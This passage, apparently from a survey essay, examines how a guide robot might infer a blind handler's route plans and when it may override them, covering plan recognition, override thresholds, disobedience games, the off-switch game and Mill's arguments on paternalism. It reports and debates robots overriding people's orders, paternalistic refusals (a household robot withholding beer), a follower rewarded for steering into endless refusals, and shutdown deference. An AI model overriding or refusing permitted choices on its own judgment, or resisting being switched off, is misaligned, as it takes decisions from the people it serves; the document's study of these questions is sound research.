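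Shvo and colleagues recommend helping with an ill-formed plan, but treating an incoherent one as a reason to improve the observer's model of the person, for instance by asking a question. They call the model adequate if it correctly predicts which plans Alice expects to work, and they prove that an adequate model never classifies a plan she believes in as incoherent. So when a handler seems to be doing something senseless, either the handler isn't following a plan at that moment or the robot has misunderstood them. The proof doesn't rule out mistakes about the world, though. If the robot's map is out of date, the robot can judge a good plan to be ill-formed.

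They also tested how much the model of the person matters, in 20 simulated rescue problems. Eve needs help and walks towards the place where she believes Alice is, but Alice has moved. Bob, the observer, knows where Alice went. When Bob's model included Eve's false belief, he ranked her true destination first in 90% of problems after seeing a tenth of her moves, and in all of them after seeing 30%. When he assumed that she knew about the move, the figures were 10% and 15%.

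These scores are for the destination, although the method also returns a plan. Bob also knew from the start what Eve falsely believed, whereas a guide robot would have to find out what its handler falsely believes. Computing time depends heavily on the planner. One planner took about four seconds on a small problem and ten minutes on a version with beliefs about beliefs about beliefs. Another solved both in under half a second. A guide robot can mostly do without these deeper levels of belief, since it needs to know what the handler believes about the street.

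Once the robot has a plan, it has to find which belief is wrong. Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith (2022), in *Resolving Misconceptions about the Plans of Agents via Theory of Mind*, do this with regression, which means working backwards from the goal to what must be true at the start. The pharmacy plan ends with the handler going in, which requires the shop to be open. Before that, the handler walks from the far kerb, which requires a clear pavement. Before that, the handler crosses the road, which requires starting at A's near kerb and a long enough gap in the traffic. The earlier steps bring the handler to the near kerb, so that requirement drops out. The remaining requirements are a clear way to A, a gap in the traffic, a clear pavement on the far side and an open shop. Any of these that is false in the robot's description and true in the handler's is a misconception.

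Shvo and colleagues tried this with 40 people who played members of an emergency team. The researchers told them, for example, that the supply tent was at the east end of the base when it was at the west end. None of the 40 had a working plan until a virtual assistant told them the fact that the program had selected, and then all 40 did. The program had received the plan and both sets of beliefs as input, and the researchers had planted the misconception themselves. The study therefore shows that correcting the right belief repairs a plan, but not whether a robot could identify that belief by watching someone.

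### People who plan only a few steps ahead

Some plans fail even though the person knows every relevant fact. People lock themselves out of the house because they didn't think of the keys. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model such a person as a planner with a limited search budget, who works in rounds:

1. The person draws a budget, which is the number of possible situations they will consider. Very small and very large budgets are unlikely.
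2. They search ahead from where they are, mostly through situations that look promising.
3. When the budget runs out, they follow the partial plan they have.
4. They plan again when it ends or when something unexpected happens.

The probability of exploring a situation s next is proportional to exp(−[c(s) + h(s)]/γ), where c(s) is the cost of getting to s, h(s) is a rough estimate of the cost from s to the goal, and γ sets how random the search is. In the maze, h measures distance and ignores locked doors, which is why the modelled player uses up a key on the door nearest the gem.

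To infer a goal, the recogniser keeps a set of hypotheses, each with a goal and a partial plan. After every observed move, it extends the plans that have run out and gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted the move. From time to time, it replaces the weakest hypotheses with copies of stronger ones. The weights therefore give probabilities for plans as well as goals, but only as far ahead as the modelled person has planned. This matters for early warnings because a handler at the corner may not have decided yet where to cross. In that case, the handler has no plan to use crossing A, only some likelihood of forming one.

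In a pilot study, eight people watched ten routes through the maze, six of them inefficient or failed, and guessed the player's goal along the way. The program's inferences correlated with theirs at 0.89, against 0.51 for a recogniser that assumed noisy but otherwise good actions. On a larger set of routes, the program ranked the true gem first 74% of the time, whether it had seen a quarter, half or three quarters of the route. The noise-based recogniser stayed at 33%, which is chance with three gems, but mainly because its calculations did not converge. A version of it that was given the routes in advance reached 44%, 60% and 80%, so the limited-planning model no longer had an advantage at the three-quarter point. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had generated the inefficient routes with the same model of limited planning that their recogniser assumed. On routes produced by five people, the program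 had ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% in a word-spelling puzzle by the three-quarter point.

Alanqary and colleagues added two further sources of error, slips and confused goals. In the spelling puzzle, a player who wants to spell "pear" may stack "paer" and correct it later. People recognise the misspelling, but the noise-based recogniser rates "reap" as more likely because it takes fewer moves from there. The extended model correlated with human judgements at 0.87 and 0.86 in the two puzzles. In the maze, versions that allowed only for slips did poorly on short-sighted plans, and a version that didn't allow for slips did poorly on slips. But in the spelling puzzle the noise-based recogniser did well on bad plans too, probably because the player needed only a move or two to undo the mistakes, which made them look much like slips.

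These tests all used a fixed list of goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) applies a later version of the model to unlisted goals, which the program generates from the observed situation. For example, when the block "i" sits on the block "n", it generates "pink" as a possible goal. A guide robot might generate possible destinations in a similar way from the shops near the handler.

### Which plan the handler has

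In the earlier example, the handler turned left at a corner, and the pharmacy then had a posterior of 0.617. Suppose that two routes to the pharmacy begin with that turn. The one over crossing A costs 10 and the one over crossing B costs 12. Under the same cost rule as before, with β still at 1:

P(A | pharmacy) = e⁻¹⁰ / (e⁻¹⁰ + e⁻¹²) = 0.881

Multiplying this by the pharmacy's unrounded posterior gives the plan "pharmacy by A" a probability of 0.543. The handler then stops at A's kerb and says "hop up". Suppose this is 20 times as likely under that plan as under any of the others. The robot multiplies the plan's probability by 20 and rescales all four probabilities so that they add up to 1.

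| Plan | After the left turn | After "hop up" at A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pharmacy by A | 0.543 | 0.960 |
| Pharmacy by B | 0.074 | 0.006 |
| Café | 0.350 | 0.031 |
| Station | 0.033 | 0.003 |

Most of the certainty comes from the ratio of 20, which is invented. With a ratio of 5, the plan's probability reaches only 0.856. A handler on the way to the café might also say "hop up" at A, to get the stopped robot to carry on along the pavement. A robot would have to learn the ratio from many walks, preferably with the same handler.

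The robot must use the handler's own costs when it infers the plan. Suppose A is dangerous in a way that the handler doesn't know about, and the robot adds 5 to its cost during inference. The route over A now has a cost of 15, which is higher than the cost of the route over B. If the best route that starts with a right turn avoids A and still has a cost of 12, "pharmacy by A" has a probability of 0.023 after the left turn and only 0.32 after "hop up". The robot therefore gives odds of about two to one that the handler means something else, even though the handler is standing at the kerb asking to cross.

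Even the 0.96 probability may cover two plans, because the handler may intend to cross on a passer-by's arm. If a quarter of those who say "hop up" there are looking for help, the plan that might need overriding, crossing without that help, has a probability of three-quarters of 0.96, or 0.72.

### Projecting the plan

The consistency check starts from the present state and applies the effects of each planned action in turn. It tests every state along the way against the global objectives, and the last state against the local objective, which here is to be at the pharmacy. The robot should use its own information for this projection, because every plan would appear to succeed under the handler's beliefs.

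For the route over A, the state at the near kerb is safe. A person walking at 1.2 metres a second takes just over eight seconds to cross the 10-metre road, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 115 metres in that time. If a car is closer than that and doesn't slow down, the plan conflicts with the global objective. The state at the far kerb is safe again. If the pharmacy turns out to be closed, the last state fails the local objective, and the robot has found a flaw that endangers nobody.

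This test is fairly easy at the kerb, where the robot can see the traffic. At the corner, the robot can't know which cars will be passing when the handler reaches A. It also shouldn't assume that the handler will step out regardless. The plan presumably includes listening for a gap, so the robot has to estimate how often this handler will misjudge one at this crossing, given the street noise and how quiet some cars are. The early check therefore gives a probability of harm for each plan, which the robot has to weight by the probability of that plan.

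### Learning to recognise trouble

Adding the harmful outcome to the list of possible goals, and intervening when it ranks highest, can fail when the harm is a side effect of the person's plan rather than its goal. *Models of Intervention* (Weerawardhana, Whitley and Roberts, 2022) gives an example in which a person crosses a grid with a pit they can't see in one square. Three routes to the destination have the same cost, and two of them go through the pit. On either route through the pit, Ramírez and Geffner's cost comparison gives the pit and the destination identical scores at every step until the person falls in.

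Weerawardhana and colleagues therefore train a classifier to decide, before each action, whether to intervene. A program maps out the ways the person could continue and marks those that pass through the harmful state. It then calculates features such as the chance of reaching that state if the person picks available actions at random, the average distance to it, and the share of its landmarks already in place. The classifier learns from labelled examples which feature values warrant an intervention.

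On standard planning problems, the classifiers' F-scores ranged from 0.72 to 1 and were usually 1. The F-score combines missed interventions and false alarms, and a perfect result scores 1. Plan recognition scored between 0.10 and 0.47 on three of the problem sets, where the safe and harmful plans overlapped closely, but at least 0.90 on a fourth, where harm developed over a longer series of distinctive steps. The full map can be too large to compute, and when the features came from a sample of plans instead, some of the classifiers' scores fell below 0.3.

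In a test with people, 136 players solved Rush Hour puzzles, which involve sliding vehicles around a crowded grid to let one car out. Each puzzle had one forbidden vehicle. The players knew they could win without moving it, but they didn't know which vehicle it was. Sixty-six of them moved it. Because people don't search for solutions the way a planner does, the classifiers used only the moves so far, including how often players undid a move and how much space they had opened around the forbidden vehicle. The best classifier had an F-score of 0.93, whether it predicted the forbidden move one, two or three moves ahead. Plan recognition with equal priors scored 0.61.

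That gap probably overstates how much the classifier learned about the players. In five of the ten puzzles, either everyone moved the forbidden vehicle or nobody did, and those five account for 71 of the 136 solutions. By the published counts, a rule that ignored the player and always guessed the more common outcome for the puzzle would score about 0.87. The classifier's inputs didn't include which puzzle was being solved, but features such as the difference from the shortest solution could reveal it. Two other features record how many moves passed before the forbidden vehicle first moved, which is close to the event the classifier is supposed to predict.

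A robot with such a classifier would detect that trouble was near without knowing what the handler was trying to do. It could stop the handler, but it would have no basis for suggesting crossing B. Weerawardhana and colleagues also assume that the user doesn't want the harmful outcome and can't foresee it, but neither is certain on a street.

### Why the plan fails

When a handler moves to cross at A and the check finds a conflict, the robot still has to work out why. There are four main possibilities.

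| Finding | What has happened at A | Evidence for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False belief | The handler thinks A has a signal | They wait for a signal's sound, or change course when told |
| Slip in execution | The handler has drifted off the pavement without meaning to cross | Nothing earlier pointed to a crossing, and they correct it at once |
| Knowingly accepted risk | The handler knows there is no signal and wants the shorter route | They have crossed here before, after a warning |
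| Changed goal | The handler was going to the station and has just decided to visit the pharmacy | Earlier movements fit the station, recent ones fit the pharmacy |

Pollack and Shvo's methods can identify the case where a person's plan rests on a false belief. This includes short-sighted plans, because someone who forgot that the pharmacy closes for lunch still believes the plan will work.

A person can slip even when their plan may be sound. Alanqary and colleagues suggest that the length of a mistake helps distinguish a slip from a bad plan. If a person takes one step out of the house and turns back for their keys, it looks like a slip. If they walk all the way to the bus stop first, they probably planned badly. A robot at the kerb can't rely on this test because it has to act before it can see how long the mistake lasts.

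A handler who knowingly accepts a risk may have no false belief to correct. The handler and the robot can agree about every item on the regression list, including how uncertain the gap in the traffic is, and disagree only about whether the shorter walk is worth the risk. Recognising such a choice does not settle whether the robot may override it. If the robot mentions the missing signal and the handler repeats the command, the handler is less likely to have a false belief about the signal but may still be wrong about how drivers behave.

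A sound plan can look flawed when the person's goal has changed. While the robot still treats the station as the local objective, any crossing looks like a mistake because the station is on the near side. The conflict disappears once the robot updates the goal, unless the new plan is itself dangerous.

People find this diagnosis hard as well. Participants in Alanqary and colleagues' experiments were good at inferring the goal and noticed 81% of the mistakes in the maze and 70% in the spelling puzzle, but they identified slips correctly only 20% of the time. A recogniser that matches human judgements about goals, as Alanqary and colleagues' does, may therefore be much worse at explaining what went wrong, and the robot needs that explanation to determine what to correct.

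Cockpit assistants dealt with a simpler version of the problem in the 1990s. Reiner Onken's group at the German armed forces' university in Munich developed one called CASSY, which was flight-tested in 1994. It compared the pilots' actions with those it expected from the flight plan and standard procedures. When the pilots deviated, it checked whether the deviation fitted a known alternative intention, such as breaking off a landing or flying around a storm. If so, CASSY adapted the flight plan; otherwise, it treated the deviation as an error and alerted the crew.

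CASSY could do this because flight crews have an explicit plan and procedures prescribe much of what pilots do. It already had the plan, so it only had to infer an intention when the crew departed from it. A guide robot could gain some of this advantage if the handler named the destination and route before setting out. But it would still sort deviations into errors and known intentions, so if a handler deviated for a good reason that nobody had listed, the robot would treat the deviation as an error.

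## Deciding whether to override

A robot that detects an apparent flaw in a handler's plan may be wrong about the flaw or about what the plan is. If it fails to override a harmful plan, the handler gets hurt or walks a long way for nothing. If it overrides a sound plan, the handler loses time and may miss a train or become disoriented. The robot therefore needs a rule for how sure it must be before overriding the plan.

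### The threshold

Let p be the probability that the plan will do harm, L the loss if it does, and C the loss from overriding a sound plan. If the robot lets the plan go ahead, the expected loss is pL. If it overrides, it loses C whenever the plan was sound, so the expected loss is (1 − p)C. Overriding is better when

pL > (1 − p)C

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + L)

The probability of harm above which the robot should override depends only on how bad it is to miss a harmful plan relative to overriding a sound one. If missing a harmful plan is 20 times as bad, the threshold is 1/21, or just under 5%.

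Horvitz derived the same kind of threshold for office software in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His program LookOut read the email a person had just opened, estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something, and brought up the calendar if the probability was high enough. To set the threshold, Horvitz assigned a utility to each of the four outcomes (the program acts or doesn't, and the person has the goal or doesn't) and found the probability at which acting and not acting have equal expected utility. Here C is how much worse acting is than not acting when the person doesn't have the goal, and L is how much better it is when they do. LookOut could also ask the person, an option that the two-way rule leaves out. Its mistakes did little harm because a person can close an unwanted calendar, whereas a handler whom the robot has wrongly turned round has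 to work out where they are.

For a robot, p is the chance of harm under each plan π, weighted by the probability of that plan and added up:

p = Σ P(π | O) · P(harm | π)

In the pharmacy example, the plan to cross at A had a probability of 0.543 after the handler turned left, and 0.960 after they stopped at A's kerb and said "hop up". Suppose the other three plans are harmless.

Suppose a car is coming, and the chance of an accident if the handler steps out is 0.3. With L at 100 and C at 5, the threshold is 5/105, or 0.048. After the left turn p is 0.543 × 0.3 = 0.163, and after "hop up" it is 0.288. Both are far above the threshold, so the kerb evidence doesn't change the decision. Any probability above 0.16 for the plan would have justified an override. Even the recogniser that wrongly used the robot's own costs, and so gave the plan only 0.32 at the kerb, would have led the robot to stop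 the handler.

Suppose instead that there is no car, but roadworks completely block the pavement beyond A. The handler would cross, find no way through and come back, a loss of 4. Overriding a sound plan is still a loss of 5, so the threshold is 5/9, or 0.556. The plan is certain to fail, so p is the probability that the handler has it. That probability is 0.543 at the corner, just below the threshold, and 0.960 at the kerb, well above it. The decision here depends on the recogniser, and a robot using the one with the wrong costs would let the handler cross for nothing.

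| | Car coming | Pavement blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss if the plan does harm (L) | 100 | 4 |
| Loss from a false override (C) | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of harm under the plan | 0.3 | 1 |
| Threshold | 0.048 | 0.556 |
| p after the left turn | 0.163 | 0.543 |
| p after "hop up" at A | 0.288 | 0.960 |

All the losses are invented, and the decision about the roadworks is sensitive to them. If C were 4.7 instead of 5, the threshold would be 0.540 and the robot would override at the corner. But the choice hardly matters that close to the threshold, because with C at 5 the expected loss is 2.17 if the robot does nothing and 2.29 if it overrides. With the car, C would have to rise to nearly 20 to change the decision at the corner.

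The rule also compares overriding now with never overriding. That is the choice at the kerb, but at the corner the robot can also wait. If the danger is cars at A, it can decide when the handler gets there, because by then it can see the traffic and knows more about the plan. So 0.163 is a poor reason to turn the handler round at the corner, even though it exceeds the threshold. Waiting makes less sense with the roadworks, because walking to A is part of the loss that overriding would prevent.

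### Is hazard detection enough?

The car example supports the objection that a robot may not need plan recognition if it overrides people only to keep them from harm. A good hazard detector might be enough, since a guide dog can refuse to step in front of a car without knowing where its handler is going.

One way to test the objection is to calculate how much a perfect recogniser would help. At the kerb, after "hop up", there is a 4% chance that the handler never meant to cross. Overriding them by mistake carries a penalty of 5, so knowing the plan for certain would reduce the average penalty by only 0.2. At the corner, the chance is 46% and the reduction is 2.3, but a robot that waits until the kerb avoids those mistakes without knowing the plan. The objection is therefore right for a danger one step ahead.

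A hazard detector would not trigger a stop for the roadworks, because nothing at the crossing is dangerous. The blocked pavement matters only if the handler plans to walk along it, not if they cross at A and turn the other way. To find this flaw in the plan, the robot has to know the handler's destination and route.

### The Intelligent Disobedience Game

Hornig and Mirsky give the objection its most exact form. Their Intelligent Disobedience Game is a Stackelberg game, which means that one player moves first and the other replies after seeing the move. The leader, who stands for the handler, proposes an action. The follower, which stands for the guide dog or robot, obeys or disobeys. If it obeys, the action happens. If it disobeys, nothing changes and the leader proposes again. The leader's actions fall into three groups:

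- goal actions, which lead straight to the goal,
- harmful actions, which injure the leader, and
- all other actions.

The leader can pick out the goal actions but can't tell the harmful ones from the rest. The follower can tell all three groups apart. The game ends when the leader reaches the goal or comes to harm.

| Event | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leader reaches the goal | +1 | 0 |
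| Leader comes to harm | −1 | −1 |
| Follower disobeys a harmful action | 0 | +1 |
| Follower disobeys a harmless action | 0 | −1 |

Only the version of the game that Hornig and Mirsky wrote for reinforcement learning gives the follower −1 when the leader comes to harm.

If the game has just one step, the follower does best by disobeying harmful actions and obeying everything else. The leader then earns 1 by proposing a goal action if one is available, and otherwise gets 0 whatever they propose. At one point Hornig and Mirsky write that the follower also disobeys harmless actions that don't reach the goal, but their formula has it obey them. Only the formula fits the payoffs, since the follower loses 1 by refusing a harmless action. This affects the objection, because the follower needs to know the goal only under the prose version. Under the formula, it never uses its ability to tell goal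 actions from other harmless ones.

Longer games can contain safety traps, which are sets of states from which no action reaches the goal and every harmless action leads only to another state in the set. The follower can refuse harmful proposals forever in a trap and earn 1 each time, while the leader never reaches the goal. The follower therefore benefits from ending up in one. A leader who is next to the goal can prevent this by repeatedly proposing the goal action, because the follower loses 1 for every refusal. Hornig and Mirsky work backwards from the goal to argue that optimal players reach it in finite time whenever it is reachable from the start. If it isn't reachable, the game begins in a trap and never ends, but the leader stays unharmed.

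The follower prefers traps because of how its payoffs are defined. If it lost 1 for every injury and every needless refusal, and gained nothing for a justified refusal, it would have no reason to prefer them.

Changing the payoffs in this way would not help with the roadworks, though. The step into a trap is harmless, so the follower loses 1 by refusing it. Reaching the goal depends on the leader choosing steps that keep it within reach, and a handler who hasn't heard about the roadworks can't do that. Every step over A and along the far pavement is safe, so the follower would obey all of them. The handler can at least walk back, which a true safety trap would not allow. So the follower doesn't need to know the goal as long as its only job is to prevent injury and the leader already knows the way.

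The game also assumes that the follower never misjudges harm. This makes p either 0 or 1, so the follower never has to weigh one mistake against another. It also assumes that a harmful action stays harmful, but at a kerb, a "hop up" that is harmful as a car approaches is safe a few seconds later, once the car has passed. Hornig and Mirsky acknowledge both limits and note that a fallible follower might obey a harmful command. They offer the game as a setting for training programs and for studying how people react to disobedience, but report no experiments of either kind.

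### Following orders or following preferences

The follower in that game refuses only what is harmful. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) asked in *Should Robots be Obedient?* whether a robot might serve a person better by disobeying any order that doesn't match what the person wants.

In their model, a person gives an order at every step, and the robot either follows it or takes another action. Both have the same reward, a weighted sum of features of the action, such as its speed and safety. Only the person knows the weights, θ. The person is noisily rational, which means they give an order with probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the action's true value to them. A high β here means an erratic person, the reverse of its meaning in Ramírez and Geffner's formula. The robot uses each order as evidence to update its estimate of θ.

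A robot can average θ over its posterior and pick the best action for those average weights. The main theorem is that, at every step, this robot's expected reward is at least as high as that of a robot that always obeys. This holds because the order is one of the available actions, so the robot departs from it only when another action has a higher expected reward on all the evidence so far. A second theorem is that this robot, which is the best possible, always obeys if and only if the person is perfectly rational. A robot designed to always obey a fallible person therefore helps that person less than it could.

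Milli and colleagues proved this for a simplified setting in which each step is independent of the last, whereas on a street the turn at the corner determines which crossing comes next. They also assumed that the robot has a correct model of the person, including which features they care about and how their mistakes arise. In their setting, mistakes are random, and serious ones are less likely than trivial ones. That describes a handler who sometimes misjudges a gap in the traffic better than one who mistakenly believes every day that A has a signal.

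The simulations used 10 actions, 10 features and a β of 2, with the weights and features drawn at random. For speed, the robot used the single set of weights that made the orders so far most likely, instead of averaging over all possible weights. Over 100 steps, its gain over an obedient robot rose towards the maximum possible, and its obedience fell until it followed only the orders that were already the best choice. More erratic people had more to gain in the end, but the gain took longer because their orders were poorer evidence of what they wanted. This robot obeys the first order whenever at least one other robot that acts on an estimate of θ would, which Milli and colleagues liken to giving the person the benefit of the doubt.

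They also found that a robot with the wrong model of the person can do worse than an obedient one, and they advise designers to err towards obedience for now. Caution is warranted even when the model is right, because the theorem doesn't count any harm from disobedience itself, so the robot overrides an order for any expected gain, however small. If people mind being overruled, the robot should override an order only when the expected gain outweighs that harm.

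### Deferring to the person

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues studied when a robot should let a person stop it. The robot is considering an action worth U to the person, but doesn't know whether U is positive or negative. It can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off. A rational person who knows U will switch it off only when U is negative. Proposing is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], which is at least max(E[U], 0), the value of the better of the other two options. With the roadworks, diverting the handler at the corner is worth 4 with probability 0.543 and −5 with probability 0.457, an average of −0.11. Proposing the diversion would be worth 2.17 if the handler could veto it whenever it was a mistake. The advantage of deferring shrinks as the robot becomes surer of U and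 as the person becomes more likely to choose badly. For example, the researchers say a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. They add that this reasoning clearly would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

But the handler at the corner can't use that veto well, because they don't know about the roadworks. The robot knows about the roadworks but not the plan, so neither can work out U alone. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) extends the game to such situations. In its example, an assistant has some code for deleting a user's files. The assistant knows whether the code suits the old or the new version of the operating system, but only the user knows which version is running. The old code is worth 3 on the old system and −1 on the new one, where it fails harmlessly. The new code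 is worth 5 on the new system and −5 on the old one, which it crashes. All four combinations are equally likely.

If the assistant always asks for permission, the user's best policy is to agree only on the new system, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant asks only about the new code and runs the old code without permission. The extra 0.75 comes from running the old code on the old system, where it is worth 3. A user who is always asked would refuse it there because they can't tell it from the new code, which crashes that system. So even a perfectly rational person may be better off with an assistant that doesn't always defer.

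Garber and colleagues also proved that a player who knows everything the other knows can safely make the decision alone. The same is true if the other player can pass on everything they have observed. On the street, this favours leaving the decision to the handler, because a robot can say "the pavement beyond A is blocked" in a couple of seconds, while the handler would need much longer to explain everything that bears on their plans. With a car close by, there may be no time even for that short sentence. The proofs assume that consulting the person has no drawback, which is roughly true at the corner but false when a delay of a few seconds matters.

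### When control should change hands

A guide robot that takes control also has to give it back. Banik and Hovakimyan have modelled such transfers as a game in which a person and a machine take turns controlling a vehicle, beginning with *Flip Co-op* (2025). In the basic version, both players try to minimize the same cost function, which includes a penalty for each transfer to reflect, for example, the effort a person needs to turn their attention back to the controls.

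In *Flip-Team* (2026), Banik and Hovakimyan explain that control should change hands only when the other party's expected future cost is lower by more than a threshold, which depends on the cost of the transfer. Suppose the machine is in control and hasn't offered to hand over. If an attempt to take over costs the person h and succeeds with probability q, they should try only when the expected saving from a successful takeover is at least h/q.

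*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) tested switching control between a person and a machine on a simulated drone that had to descend to a set height. Control programs played both roles, and the person's program was more effective but used more effort. Well-timed switching had a total score of 40.5, where lower is better, compared with 43.2 when the person always flew and 45.6 when the machine did. A simpler rule, which gave the person control whenever the drone was too far from its target, scored 55.3. It did worse than never switching because it didn't account for the penalty for transferring control or the chance that the person wouldn't take over.

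In a simulated lane-keeping task from *Flip-Team*, the best switching policy lowered a bound on the worst-case cost by 19% compared with leaving the machine in control. It lowered the bound by only about 1% compared with leaving the person in control, so most of the benefit came from having the person drive.

None of these games includes a robot override, because control passes from the person to the machine only if both agree, but the point about transfer penalties still applies to a guide robot. Suppose each transfer carries a penalty of 1 for the handler. With the roadworks, the robot should take over only when p rises above (C + 1)/(C + L), or 0.667, and should return control only when p falls below (C − 1)/(C + L), or 0.444. A robot that used a single threshold of 0.556 might repeatedly stop and release the handler as its estimate fluctuated.

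### Mill's bridge

In all these models, a large enough expected benefit justifies taking the decision away from the person. An older argument, from the English philosopher John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), makes the justification depend on what the person knows. Mill imagines someone about to cross an unsafe bridge, with no time for anyone to warn them. He argues that a bystander may seize them and turn them back without really infringing their liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires and the person "does not desire to fall into the river".

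When crossing is dangerous but not certain to cause harm, Mill thinks only the person can judge whether their reason for crossing is worth the risk, so others should warn them but not stop them by force. He makes exceptions for children, people who are delirious, and people too excited or absorbed to think clearly.

A handler who says "hop up" because they haven't heard an electric car is much like the person at the bridge. Mill's example doesn't fully settle the case, because an accident isn't certain and has a probability of 0.3. But the handler hasn't chosen to take this risk, because they don't know about it. The robot can reasonably hold them back for as long as it takes to tell them.

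Another handler may know that A has no signal, have judged the gaps in the traffic there for years, and want the shorter walk. On Mill's view, the robot may warn this handler but not stop them. The threshold rule treats both handlers alike if the probability of harm is the same. To let the second one cross, the robot would have to set the penalty for a false override above 40 instead of at 5. A designer could choose such a figure, but that would build Mill's conclusion into the numbers. The robot would also still override the handler if L were large enough, whereas Mill's principle concerns who has the right to decide, whatever the size of the loss.

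### The case against paternalism, and the reply

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choice for their own good. Mill holds that individuals should control the part of life that chiefly concerns them, and a person's route to the pharmacy seems to fall within it. The robot knows little about what the walk is for. If the pharmacy closes in five minutes and the handler needs medicine tonight, the detour over B is far worse than the robot's value for C implies, and the handler is the one who knows this. Someone other than the handler also judges how large L should be. A manufacturer who expects blame for accidents but not for wasted journeys has a reason to set L high and C low.

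The argument is especially strong for a blind handler. Blind handlers lack some information about the street, which the robot can supply, but they can still decide what risks are worth taking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' distinction between a toddler and a disabled adult supports this, since the toddler wouldn't know what to do with the information.

The main reply is that obeying an order doesn't always respect what the person wants. Milli and colleagues' theorem shows that a robot can serve a fallible person's own preferences better by sometimes disobeying. The same reasoning applies to Mill's bridge example. Mill also allows exceptions for adults who aren't thinking clearly at that moment, which might include a handler absorbed in a phone call. But the theorem doesn't address objections to the interference itself, because the reward in the model depends only on which action the robot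 takes, not on who chose it.

Mirsky argues for a broader kind of overriding, in which the robot departs from commands to serve people's long-term well-being and ethical reasoning. This is harder to defend than stopping someone from walking in front of a car. Slavkovik and colleagues discuss a household robot that refuses to bring its owner a beer because the owner is an alcoholic. A guide robot that applied the same standard might refuse to lead a handler to a pub. The handler's plan would work and they would know everything the robot knew, so the robot would be substituting its own view of how they should live for theirs.

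Slavkovik and colleagues take a position between these. They hold that people should be able to overrule a refusal made for their own safety if they have the authority to do so and accept liability. A surgeon who judges a risky technique necessary, for example, may sometimes know better than a cautious medical robot. But people should not be able to overrule a refusal that protects others, such as workers nearby, because those others haven't consented to the risk.

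On a street, this rule would protect the handler's choice less than it seems to. A driver who brakes or swerves to avoid a pedestrian may be hurt too, so almost any refusal to cross in front of a car could count as protecting others. The designer would have to decide how much risk to the driver justifies a refusal. Crossing an empty road towards a pavement blocked by roadworks endangers nobody else, so the handler should have the last word once they know about the roadworks.

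Mill's distinction also makes the recogniser useful when a car is coming, where the threshold made it seem unnecessary. A hazard detector can detect the car, but not whether the handler knows about it and means to cross anyway. "Hop up" sounds the same in either case. Pollack and Shvo's methods try to infer the handler's beliefs, which determine whether the robot is preventing an accident the handler never chose to risk or overruling a decision that was the handler's to make.

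## Choosing between asking, warning, proposing and blocking

The threshold rule treats an override as a single act, but a robot that expects a plan to fail can respond in several ways, some of which leave the choice with the handler. Suppose the pavement beyond crossing A is blocked, or a car is coming, and the handler stops at A's kerb. The table lists the robot's options, starting with the one that leaves the handler the most control.

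| Intervention | Example at crossing A | What the robot must have inferred | Level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask | "Are you crossing here?" | Which plans are plausible | 1 |
| Warn | "The far pavement is blocked." | The flaw in the plan | 1 |
| Propose | "Shall we use the lights at B?" | The goal | 1 |
| Decline | Stand still after "forward" | That this step leads to harm or failure | 2 |
| Blend | Bend the handler's path away from the kerb | Which way the handler wants to move next | 2 |
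| Block | Hold the handler back | The hazard | 3 |

The last column refers to Mirsky's 0-to-5 scale of disobedience. At level 1 the robot supports what the person is doing, and this can include interrupting with a question. Warnings and proposals also fit there, because the handler can ignore them. At level 2 the robot sometimes disregards the person's input, as a guide dog does when it refuses to cross. At level 3 it temporarily takes control, like a dog that pulls its handler away from an obstacle. Levels 4 and 5, where a machine breaks the constraints on its own operation or rejects its whole mission, have no obvious use in correcting a handler's route.

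Mirsky's levels measure how independent the machine is, not how much the person loses when it overrides them. One level 1 example is a grammar checker that corrects a legal document even after the user has dismissed the correction. That user loses more than a handler whose dog stands still. The example also conflicts with Mirsky's own description of level 1, in which the user decides whether to accept a correction.

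The milder interventions often require more inference. A robot can block without knowing the handler's destination, but it can't sensibly propose crossing B, which would be a pointless detour if the handler is visiting a house directly across from A. To give a useful warning, it has to work out which one of the facts it knows about the street the handler's plan depends on. A robot with a poor recogniser can therefore only ask open questions ("Where are you going?") or block.

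### The price of a question

In the roadworks example, letting the handler walk to the blocked pavement was a loss of 4, and overriding a sound plan was a loss of 5. Suppose the robot can also ask about the plan. Asking is a loss of 1, for the handler's time and attention, and the answer tells the robot for certain whether to override.

| | At the corner (p = 0.543) | At the kerb (p = 0.960) |
| --- | --- | --- |
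| Obey | 2.17 | 3.84 |
| Override | 2.29 | 0.20 |
| Ask | 1 | 1 |

At the corner, the robot should ask. At the kerb it should intervene, because a question could save only 0.20. If a question costs q, asking is best when

q < pL and q < (1 − p)C

With these figures, that means any p between 0.25 and 0.8. The range narrows as the penalty for asking, q, increases, and it disappears when q reaches LC/(L + C), or 2.22.

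The calculation assumes that the handler loses nothing from a correct override. If handlers lose more than about 0.83 whenever the robot overrules them without asking, even when it is right, asking is better at the kerb too. The calculation also assumes that the handler has decided where to cross and answers truthfully.

A warning may be better than a question here. "The far pavement is blocked" takes no longer to say than "Are you crossing here?", and the handler can use it without telling the robot anything. If the robot asks first and the answer is yes, it still has to give the warning. A question is more useful when the robot knows of several possible problems, such as a closed shop, a broken signal and a blocked pavement, and would otherwise have to list them all.

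If a car is coming, the robot can ask the handler a question, but it has to keep them at the kerb while it waits for an answer.

### Choosing the question

In *Sequential Plan Recognition* (2017; journal version 2018), Mirsky, Stern and colleagues worked out how a recogniser can narrow down its hypotheses by asking the person about one plan at a time. Each hypothesis is a set of plans that together explain the observed actions, because the person may be pursuing several goals at once. The plans may be incomplete, with later steps still open.

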